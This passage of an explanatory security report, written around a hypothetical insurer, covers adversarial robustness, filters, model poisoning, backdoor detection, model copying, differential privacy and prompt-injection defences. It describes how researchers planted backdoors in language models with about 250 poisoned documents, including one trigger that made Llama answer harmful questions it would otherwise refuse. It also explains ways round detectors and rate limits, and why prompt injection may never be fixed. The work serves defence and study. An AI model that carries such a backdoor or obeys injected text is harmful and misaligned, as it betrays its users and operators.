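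The first drawback is the extra computation. Each round of the search takes roughly as much calculation as an ordinary training step, so training with seven rounds takes about eight times as much as ordinary training. Several common methods use ten rounds, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which would raise the figure to about eleven times. Robust models also need to be bigger, because a boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD could fail to learn and assign every image to the same class.

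### Robust accuracy and its price

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a more effective attack. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table below come from its 2026 listing, except the figure for the 2017 method, which comes from the 2020 listing. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. ImageNet is closer to a commercial task than CIFAR-10 because it has 1,000 classes and larger pictures.

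| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Best of the same design as the undefended model | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Best overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Best overall | 78.80% | 62.12% |

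The best CIFAR-10 score has risen by about eight points since late 2020, when it was 65.87%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes, but research continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised a small network's accuracy under a group of attacks by 4.99%, again with a modest fall in clean accuracy.

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, which doesn't show how much accuracy a buyer would lose by choosing one over an ordinary model. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest of four tests to 17.5 on the hardest. The ImageNet figure, 8.5 points, is the most dependable because he could match every design exactly on that test. On the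 others, he often had to use a related design.

Whether 8.5 points is too much depends on how often attacks happen. On the ImageNet test, the average robust model classifies 46.7% of images correctly under attack. Suppose that an undefended model would get every attacked image wrong, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images it receives. If a successful attack does five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about 3.5%. Few businesses see attacks on that scale, which may justify some of them leaving their models undefended. Security-critical products such as malware filters are different because attackers may supply a large share of their inputs.

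Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling ordinary problems such as bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image degradation, so fog may be an exception. But a vendor whose customers might photograph cars in fog would want to know about this before release.

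Protection also fades outside the limit used in training. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network fell from about 47% to 33%, then 22%, then 11% as the permitted change grew. Using a different measure of size can matter as much as allowing a larger change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks each model under three measures, on the grounds that a single measure can hide the model's worst failures.

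### Randomised smoothing

An adversarially trained model may still fail against a cleverer attack. Randomised smoothing rules this out for input changes up to a certain size. Cohen and colleagues proved the exact guarantee that this existing method gives.

The operator starts with any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g on top of it. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs each copy through f and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top answer to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

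R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is therefore about 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered one. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts every noisy copy by δ, but most of the copies still fall in the same region as before. The most harmful classifier consistent with p has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that classifier the probability of the top answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 would leave the probability at 75% or more. The worst-case probability reaches 50%, where another answer could win, exactly when ‖δ‖ = R.

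Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value was one half or less, the program declined to answer. Sampling also limits the radius the program can certify to a little under 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

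A larger σ raises that cap but drowns more of the picture in noise. These were the results on ImageNet:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate took 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of pictures. The base classifier also has to cope with noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes ways to avoid training from scratch, such as removing the noise from each copy before it reaches an existing model.

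A certificate is useful even though the operator never sees the original photograph. If the radius around the photograph that arrives is 0.64, and someone altered it by less than that, g would have given the same answer for the original. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that such a small alteration did not change it.

The radius is also small in everyday terms. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them moves each by less than half a brightness level. An attacker who moves each value by 4 levels, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows, makes an ℓ2 change of about 6. A sticker that turns a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white makes a change of at least 20. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports work on certifying regions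 of other shapes, but the standard method covers only changes within this small radius, which an attacker can exceed.

### Filters and detectors

A company that can't retrain its model can try to clean or screen the inputs instead. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, surveys these defences for predictive models but does not test any. Feature squeezing, which they consider promising, reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths differences between neighbouring pixels. This tends to remove small crafted changes, so the attacker has to make larger and more visible ones.

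Squeezing can also help detect crafted inputs. The operator runs the model on the original and the squeezed copy, and treats a large difference between the outputs as suspicious. A genuine photograph should produce similar outputs, while a crafted one often depends on fine detail that squeezing removes. Brink and colleagues point out that squeezing loses information. It can also remove genuine detail, such as a hairline crack in a bumper.

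Many defences of this kind looked strong when published but soon failed, because their inventors had tested them against attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who knows about a detector looks for a δ that changes the model's answer and keeps the detector's score below its alarm level. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Cohen and colleagues cite their paper, among others, as evidence that untested promises of robustness seldom last.

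Filters often fail for a related reason. Attacks such as PGD use the gradient to calculate which way to change each pixel. If a filter rounds colours to a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. The harmful inputs still exist, but the attacker can't find them in the usual way. The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or by crafting inputs on a substitute model that has no filter. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

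RobustBench generally excludes defences that hide gradients, act randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because Croce and colleagues found that these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. Randomised smoothing is an exception to this pattern because it comes with a proof. Changes to training have failed too. Four published training methods on the 2020 leaderboard produced models that scored 89% to 94% on clean images but only 0% to 1.35% under attack.

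That record is a reason not to count a filter towards a model's measured robustness, but a cheap filter may still be worth having. Vassilev and colleagues describe images that phishing gangs had cropped and blurred by hand, and many such attackers will give up or move on when a trick stops working.

False alarms limit what an operator can do with a detector. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 honest photographs and 20 crafted ones, and its detector flags 80% of the crafted ones and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 516 photographs, of which only 16 are crafted. The insurer could justify asking all those customers for another photograph, but not rejecting their claims.

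### Changes that no pixel limit describes

The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* are meant to apply to any type of data or model, but most of the measured evidence concerns small changes to images. For a fraud score, the size of the change δ means very little because it doesn't reflect how hard the change is to make. A fraudster can easily misreport the time of an accident by six hours, but would have to wait two years to add two years to the age of a policy.

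The developer can still use the min-max objective by replacing the limit ε with a list of changes an attacker could realistically make. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective in this general form, with a set of allowed changes that the developer chooses. For the hypothetical insurer's fraud score, the set might include the time of the accident, the wording of the description and the choice of repairer, but not the claims history, which the insurer holds itself. The vendor would then train the model on the most misleading version of each fraudulent claim that changes to those fields could produce. Writing the list is hard, because the training doesn't protect the model against tricks that nobody thought of.

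A simpler option is to drop the fields that are easiest to fake. Brink and colleagues include this among their defences because it gives an attacker fewer inputs to manipulate. But the model also loses any information those fields held about honest claims.

Attackers who modify malware have to make sure the file still runs, but they can add as much harmless content as they like, as in the attack on Cylance's antivirus. A developer can block this method by designing the model so that extra content can raise a file's malware score but never lower it. The model then can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, which will probably make it somewhat less accurate.

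Lowering the camera angle changes nearly every pixel in a photograph of a car, by far more than any limit (ε) used in the leaderboard tests, yet the result is still a genuine photograph. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand a customer who chooses the angle to mislead it.

### The insurer's damage grader

A dishonest customer can mislead the damage grader with a genuine photograph taken to deceive or with an edited one. Taking a misleading photograph needs no technical skill and is probably much more common than editing one, so the vendor should address it first. It can add the dusk and low-angle photographs suggested in the previous section to the training set, along with photographs affected by flash, blur and poor focus. Croce and colleagues provide code for testing models on twelve realistic kinds of image degradation, including low light,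 flash and motion blur. More varied training photographs should also make the grader more accurate for honest customers, which adversarial training usually does not.

Adversarial training would help mainly with edited pictures. Going by the ImageNet averages, it would be worthwhile only if edited pictures made up several per cent of all submissions, or if each one cost the insurer far more than the misgrading of an unedited picture. The vendor could reasonably wait for evidence of either condition, provided it tells the insurer that the model is undefended against such edits.

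Smoothing is a poor fit because, if the ImageNet results are any guide, the grader would get a third of ordinary pictures wrong in return for a guarantee against changes too small to see. A claims department would find that hard to accept. It could accept the computing time, since 10,000 photographs at 110 seconds each would take about 13 days on one graphics card of the kind Cohen and colleagues used.

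Measures outside the model are cheaper and protect against more attacks. If customers have to take the picture inside the insurer's app, they can't easily edit it first, although a determined fraudster could photograph a doctored image on a screen. The app should not show the grade straight away and then allow another try, because a customer could keep experimenting until the grade improved. Limiting resubmissions also makes such experimenting harder.

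The app can also ask for a second photograph. Two pictures taken at dusk from the same spot will mislead the grader in the same way, so the second request has to change the conditions that a trick depends on, for example by picking an angle at random and turning on the flash. If a trick fools the grader 40% of the time and the two results were independent, it would fool the grader twice in only 16% of cases.

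Simple rules can then decide which claims go to a person. A handler might grade the damage whenever the two photographs get different grades, the picture is too dark, or a squeezed copy gets a different grade from the original. This works well against edited pixels, because the edits are designed to be invisible to people and the handler will see the car as it is. Human review is less effective against staged damage, such as an accurate photograph of a real dent from last year. To catch that, the insurer needs its own records or someone to inspect the car.

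Earlier, the insurer chose to inspect vehicles only for claims above £2,000. Fraudsters who work out the threshold will claim £1,900. If the insurer also inspected a random 5% of the smaller claims, a ring that filed twenty of them would face a 64% chance of at least one inspection, however well its photographs fooled the model.

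## How are training data and models protected from tampering, leakage and copying?

Defences against crafted inputs depend on the model being sound. An attacker who reaches the training data or the model's file can corrupt it before anyone uses it, and one who can only send queries may still learn what it contains. A company can prove that nobody has altered a file since its maker released it, but has no reliable way to prove that the file was clean when released. Limiting queries and giving less detailed answers slows copying but does not prevent it. Differential privacy can protect personal data more strongly by setting a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about any one record, though it reduces accuracy.

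### How tampering gets into a product

The vendor of the insurer's claims product might take some of its training photographs itself, download others from a public collection, and pay contractors to label them all with a damage grade. Someone could alter the public collection before the vendor downloads it, or a contractor could deliberately label write-offs as minor damage. The NCSC advises companies to vet labellers according to the harm that wrong labels could do, or to divide the data so that no labeller handles the whole set. Its original 2022 principles also suggest giving each item to several labellers and checking a random sample of the labels on bought data.

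A vendor that downloads a trained model takes on risks from the model maker's data as well as from the vendor's own. Someone may also have changed the weights after training or hidden malicious code in the file.

It is hard to say how often tampering, leakage or copying happens. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which the NCSC co-signed, reports that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have fallen victim, but it doesn't name them or describe the attacks. The NCSC considers data poisoning extremely difficult to detect, so few cases would probably come to light anyway.

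### How few documents plant a backdoor

Researchers used to measure the poisoning of language models as a percentage of the training text. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of that text could plant backdoors. This seemed fairly reassuring for large models, because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to write and get published.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio.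 The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on half or double that amount.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

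To test the attack, the team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text the model then produced. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At the earlier figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

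Other experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. In this experiment, the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. The team got similar results when it fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public interface.

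The study does not establish whether 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. Its largest model was small by commercial standards, and the attack only aimed to produce gibberish; more complex behaviour might take more examples. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early survives later safety training, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. The fine-tuning result is more worrying for a company like the claims vendor. A vendor that adapts a language model with a few thousand examples from contractors is working at the last stage of training, so there may be no later safety training to remove a backdoor.

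Poisoned documents are hard to find by reading when there are only 250 of them. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set holds 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the 250. Software can check every document, and a filter that wrongly discarded one clean document in a thousand would remove about 260,000, too small a share to matter much to the developer. The filter also doesn't need to catch every poisoned document. Removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments.

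But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 got through. Random tokens are also much easier to recognise than a backdoor written in good prose. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to answer particular prompts that never appeared in its training text, so even a good filter can't rule out a backdoor. The developer's main advantage is that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer decides how to look for it.

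### Records, hashes and signatures

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that, for data, prevention often works better than detection. It recommends holding outside data on isolated machines, checking it automatically for poisoning and other malicious content, and moving it to internal systems only once it passes.

The company should also record where its data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the NCSC and other agencies, recommends a signed ledger where staff can add entries but can't change existing ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. If the company crops a photograph and keeps the result, it adds the cropped version as a new entry. If a public collection turns out to contain poisoned pictures, the company can use the ledger to find the models trained on them and go back to an earlier version. Provision 8.2 of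 the UK government's Code calls for part of this record.

A cryptographic hash lets the insurer check that a file is unchanged, but not who published the hash. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's download page and replaces the model can also replace the hash printed beside it. With a digital signature, the vendor signs the hash using a private key stored elsewhere, and the insurer checks the signature using the matching public key. The attacker would then also have to steal the private key.

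A signature, like a hash, can't show that the original was clean. If someone had poisoned the vendor's photographs before training, the insurer would install an authentic copy of a backdoored model. A hash of the altered language model that Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face would have matched every download.

Buyers can ask for more than a hash. The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models contain no *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign this, so the insurer would learn more by asking what the supplier checked and how.

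### Opening a model file

Opening a model file can run malicious code on the computer, even if the model itself performs well. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that runs their own program, for example to steal passwords.

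The NCSC recommends scanning model files before use, but scanners do not catch everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that in 2025 researchers found malicious model files on popular sharing sites that the sites' security checks had not flagged.

A format that stores only the weights and a description of them is safer because it contains no instructions to run. If the vendor has to open an older file, it can often set the loading software to accept only weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers that these measures rarely have significant downsides. Few defences in this field are as cheap for what they achieve, so a company has little excuse for not using them.

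A model saved in a safe format can still have a backdoor in its weights. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. A separate program has to reassemble and run the pieces, so a file containing only weights should be less useful to the attacker. The NCSC adds that attackers have more room to hide things in a model that is much larger than its task requires.

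The vendor also needs an inventory of its product's components so that it can identify and replace bad ones. A machine-learning bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software libraries in a product. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends also keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before adding it. If researchers announced that a popular image model had a backdoor, a vendor with a good inventory could find out within minutes whether its damage grader was built on that model.

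### Looking for a backdoor in a bought model

A buyer who re-runs evaluations under provision 7.3 of the Code will probably miss a well-made backdoor, judging by the results from Souly and colleagues. Their poisoned Llama model scored about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests and behaved normally on prompts without the trigger phrase. Similar phrases usually didn't activate the backdoor either, so a tester who guessed one would probably have seen nothing unusual.

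Researchers have developed ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger, three of which the NCSC listed in 2022:

- Clustering groups the training examples by the activity they cause inside the model. Photographs that an attacker has falsely labelled "write-off" may form a separate group from the real write-offs.
- Trigger reconstruction searches for the smallest patch that would push every photograph into a given grade. If most grades need a patch covering a third of the picture, but "write-off" needs only one the size of a sticker, someone has probably planted a backdoor.
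- Pruning removes parts of the network that ordinary inputs seldom use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It can also make the model less accurate.

The NCSC said then that it could not confidently recommend these techniques, because researchers had tested them mainly in academic settings. The revised principles still treat them as a last resort for companies that have to use untrusted data. The NCSC prefers that companies generate synthetic data or use methods that need less data.

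Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models they had backdoored to switch to German and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the attack slowly became less reliable. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why. A vendor that fine-tunes a downloaded model may weaken a backdoor by accident, but can't count on removing it.

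### Retraining on the insurer's own claims

Hashes and signatures do little to protect the fraud model from poisoning, because the poisoned examples would be genuine records from the insurer's own database, each correctly signed. The NCSC advises companies to treat a retrained model as a new one, run it beside the old one before release, and have a person investigate if the two differ by more than a set amount.

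The vendor could keep 1,000 proven frauds as a fixed test set. Suppose the old model flags 820 of them and the new one flags 815. That small drop could hide a much larger one among the 40 frauds involving one particular repairer, from 34 flagged to 12, if the new model flags slightly more frauds elsewhere. The vendor would see this only if it compared the models by repairer, region and type of claim as well as in total. It also has to protect the test set because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, a comparison against poisoned reference data is worthless.

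A fixed set of old frauds won't include a ring's new method. The random inspections suggested for the damage grader would help here too, because the insurer, not the ring, chooses which claims to inspect. If inspectors found fraud in 4% of the claims that the model scored as safe, up from 1% a year earlier, the insurer would have good reason to investigate before releasing the next model. The rise wouldn't prove poisoning, since fraudsters may have changed their methods.

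The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes ensembles, in which a developer trains several models on different parts of the data and compares them. If the vendor divided the claims among ten models by repairer, a ring that used one garage could corrupt only one model, whose scores would stand out from those of the other nine. However, the ring could corrupt all ten models if it used ten garages.

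Ensembles might in principle also protect language models. If a developer split its training data at random into ten sets, 250 poisoned documents would be divided into about 25 per set, well below the 100 that were too few to poison a model in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the text and would probably be much worse, so most developers probably wouldn't try it.

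### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't reach a model's file may still be able to copy the model by querying it. A simple case shows why the amount of detail in each answer matters. Suppose the fraud score s came from a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, on 20 numbers x₁ to x₂₀ that describe a claim. The model would multiply each number by a weight and add a constant b:

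ln(s / (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

A linear model with 20 weights and a bias, b, has 21 unknowns. Each query that returns an exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model.

If the interface answers only "refer" or "pay", the attacker has to search for the boundary between the two. They take one invented claim that the model refers and one that it pays, submit a claim halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. After 17 halvings they know where the boundary lies to within 1/131,072 of the original gap. Twenty such points determine the whole boundary, so the attack takes about 340 queries. The copy is accurate enough for a fraudster's purposes because it will make the same decision as the original on nearly every claim.

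In this example, the model can still be copied when its answers are coarser, but copying it takes about 16 times as many queries. The NCSC also accepts that attackers can work from a model's bare output, though with more difficulty. A real fraud model would probably have a more complicated boundary and take far more queries to copy.

The NCSC's 2022 principles suggest asking whether users need a confidence figure to several decimal places. A screen that shows results to a person is also safer than an interface that lets software collect them automatically. In the insurer's case, the vendor's engineers might see exact scores while claims handlers see only "refer" or "pay".

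But handlers also have to judge whether the model is right, and Sotiropoulos recommends showing them the reasons behind an output. Those reasons would help someone copy the model, because they show which features matter. The insurer should probably accept that risk for its own staff, who are few and identifiable, and withhold the reasons from everyone else.

### Why splitting queries defeats a rate limit

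Provision 6.2 of the Code gives a cap on queries as an example of a control, but an attacker can weaken it by opening more accounts. An attack that needs Q queries takes Q / (kc) days with k accounts, each capped at c queries a day. In an invented example, copying the model takes 50,000 queries, the cap is 500 queries per account per day, and honest users send a total of 20,000 queries a day.

| Attacker's accounts | Queries per account per day | Days needed | Increase in total traffic |
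|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 500 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 200 | 25 | 10 | 25% |

With one account, the attack takes more than three months, so the vendor will have retrained the model before the attacker finishes. With 40 accounts, it takes less than three days, but traffic doubles and every account reaches the cap. An attacker with 200 accounts uses only a twentieth of each account's allowance, and no rule about individual accounts would detect the attack.

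The cap is therefore less effective when accounts are easy to open. If anyone can register with an email address, an attacker can open 200 accounts in an afternoon. The attacker would need access to many employees' logins if every account belonged to a named employee of a company under contract. The vendor can also set a cap for each customer organisation and treat accounts that share a payment card or network address as one.

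The content of queries can also reveal an attack. Genuine claims tend to resemble one another, while someone copying a model submits odd combinations or long runs of claims that differ in one detail. The NCSC advises developers to decide early what normal queries look like. When an account departs from that pattern, a common response is to slow it down. This seems wiser than blocking it, because a wrongly suspected user loses only a little time.

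Rate limits do much less against membership inference than against model copying, which takes many queries. An attacker may need only a handful of queries to find out whether a neighbour's claim was in the training data.

### What a model reveals about people

The best protection is to choose training data so that a person's presence in it reveals little. The vendor could train on all settled claims, instead of only those the insurer referred to investigators, and use the referral as a label. Presence in the data would then show only that the person once made a claim. An attacker might still try to infer the label, but could not learn it from presence alone.

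The NCSC warns that a model with too much capacity for its dataset is more likely to memorise the data. A smaller model should leak less and is often easier to understand. Hiding exact scores also helps, because the simplest form of membership inference relies on the model's loss on a record, which an attacker can't calculate from a decision such as "refer" or "pay".

The vendor can also remove or disguise personal details before training, for example by replacing real names and addresses with realistic false ones (data masking). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, such methods do not prevent attackers from extracting data but reduce the harm if they succeed. The methods give little protection against someone who knows the date, place and amount of a claim and wants to find out whether that claim was in the training data.

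In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central model. Insurers could build a joint fraud model this way without showing one another their claims. The NSA recommends combining federated learning with secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let participants calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. The finished model may still leak information about the records it was trained on.

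### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

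The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model without the record. The term δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and developers set δ low enough to make that chance negligible.

The definition of differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. Suppose an attacker labels someone a member of the training data whenever the trained model falls in some set S, and chooses S so that 0.1% of non-members are wrongly labelled. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the probability of S for a member is at most e² times the probability for a non-member, so the attacker correctly identifies at most about 0.74% of members.

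Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 were in the training data. On average, the attacker will correctly name at most 15 members and wrongly name 98 other people, which makes the list almost useless for blackmail. If the attacker accepts false alarms for 10% of non-members, however, the limit rises to 74% of members, so the guarantee is strongest against an attacker who needs to keep false alarms low.

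It is weaker against an attacker who already has good reason to suspect a particular person. The last column of the table shows how certain an attacker who starts with a 50% suspicion could become.

| ε | Members identified at 0.1% false alarms, at most | Certainty after starting at 50%, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

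These are upper bounds, and real attacks often fall well short of them. But a supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little, because a guarantee with ε = 8 rules out almost nothing.

The insurer should also ask what counts as one record. If each record is a claim with an ε of 2, the ε for a customer who has made three claims can be as high as 6. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceiling for that customer would be about 40%.

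Repeated training weakens the privacy guarantee in the same way. If the vendor trains four quarterly models with ε = 2 each and includes the same claim in all of them, the total ε can reach 8 against someone who sees all four. More careful accounting often gives a lower total, but the vendor still has to plan for the whole series of models.

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. It also doesn't hide general patterns, so an outsider could still reconstruct the typical traits of claims marked as fraud.

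### What privacy costs in accuracy

This protection makes published figures less accurate, especially small ones. Suppose the insurer publishes how many of a repairer's jobs it referred for investigation. Adding or removing one record changes this count by at most 1, so the insurer can satisfy the definition, with δ = 0, by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. With ε = 2, the noise is smaller than 1.5 in 95% of cases. An error of 1.5 is half the true figure for a repairer with 3 referrals, but only 0.05% for one with 3,000. Reducing ε to 0.5 makes the noise four times as large.

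Training a model is harder because it involves many numbers and steps. In the usual method, the training program limits how far each record can move the weights in one step, then adds noise to the combined movement. This takes more computation because the program has to calculate and limit each record's effect separately. The NSA warns, without giving figures, that the computation required may restrict the use of privacy techniques and that protecting against membership inference reduces accuracy.

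The accuracy lost through differential privacy depends on ε, the amount of data and how rare the important cases are, so a figure from another product would be a poor guide. The vendor should train the fraud model with and without differential privacy and compare the two on claims that neither has seen, checking rare kinds of fraud separately. If only 30 past claims show a particular scheme, the noise may prevent the model from learning it, even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

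The limit on each record's influence would also restrict the effect of a single poisoned claim. But the guarantee weakens with every extra record, as it does for a customer who has several claims, so it would offer almost no protection against a ring that had filed dozens.

If only the insurer's own staff can query a fraud model, the accuracy lost on rare frauds through differential privacy may well outweigh the gain in privacy, since access control and coarse answers already keep most attackers away. The case for differential privacy is much stronger if the vendor wants to sell the trained model to other insurers, because a buyer who holds the file can query it without limit and see exact scores.

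## How are language-model products defended against prompt injection and jailbreaks?

Developers mainly defend these products by marking text that comes from outsiders, training models to give it less authority, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and limiting what the product can do after reading outside text. The first three make attacks fail more often. In most of the tests that two leading AI companies published in 2026, their newest models resisted over 99% of individual injection attempts. Only limiting what the product can do can guarantee that injected text won't trigger a particular action, but it does little against jailbreaks, where the harm is in what the model writes.

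### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

Web developers have largely solved SQL injection, a problem that looks similar to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through a web form. They use parameterised queries, where the developer sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, such as "find claims where the surname is ___", and sends the customer's entry separately to fill the gap. Because the command is already set, the database treats the entry as a surname even if it reads "delete every claim".

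In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, warned that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, as databases can. An application puts its developer's instructions and a stranger's email into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concluded that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

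He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model. Companies should therefore manage prompt injection as a residual risk, reducing both its likelihood and the damage it can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

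Chat models receive their input as separate messages, with special markers that distinguish the application's instructions from the user's words and from the results of tools. But the model has to learn from examples what to do with those markers, and nothing forces it to act on them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes FocalLoRA, a method that changes the model's internals by finding and adjusting the attention heads (components that relate one part of a text to another) that respond to conflicting instructions. This may make the model more reliable, but treating the sources differently is still learned behaviour.

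David C's argument therefore holds as a claim about what defences can guarantee. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the argument doesn't show that attacks must succeed often, and successful attacks may still become rare enough to tolerate even if nobody can remove the underlying flaw. A persuasive letter can also fool an insurer's claims handlers, but a fraudster has to deceive each handler separately. One piece of text on a public page, however, can compromise any agent that reads it, as Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card (a safety report) for the model Claude Opus 5.

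### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest defence is to show the model which text it should not obey. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this at Microsoft:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "pay in full" reaches the model as "pay^in^full".
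- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code, such as base64, that a capable model can read.

In each case the application's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to follow anything inside it.

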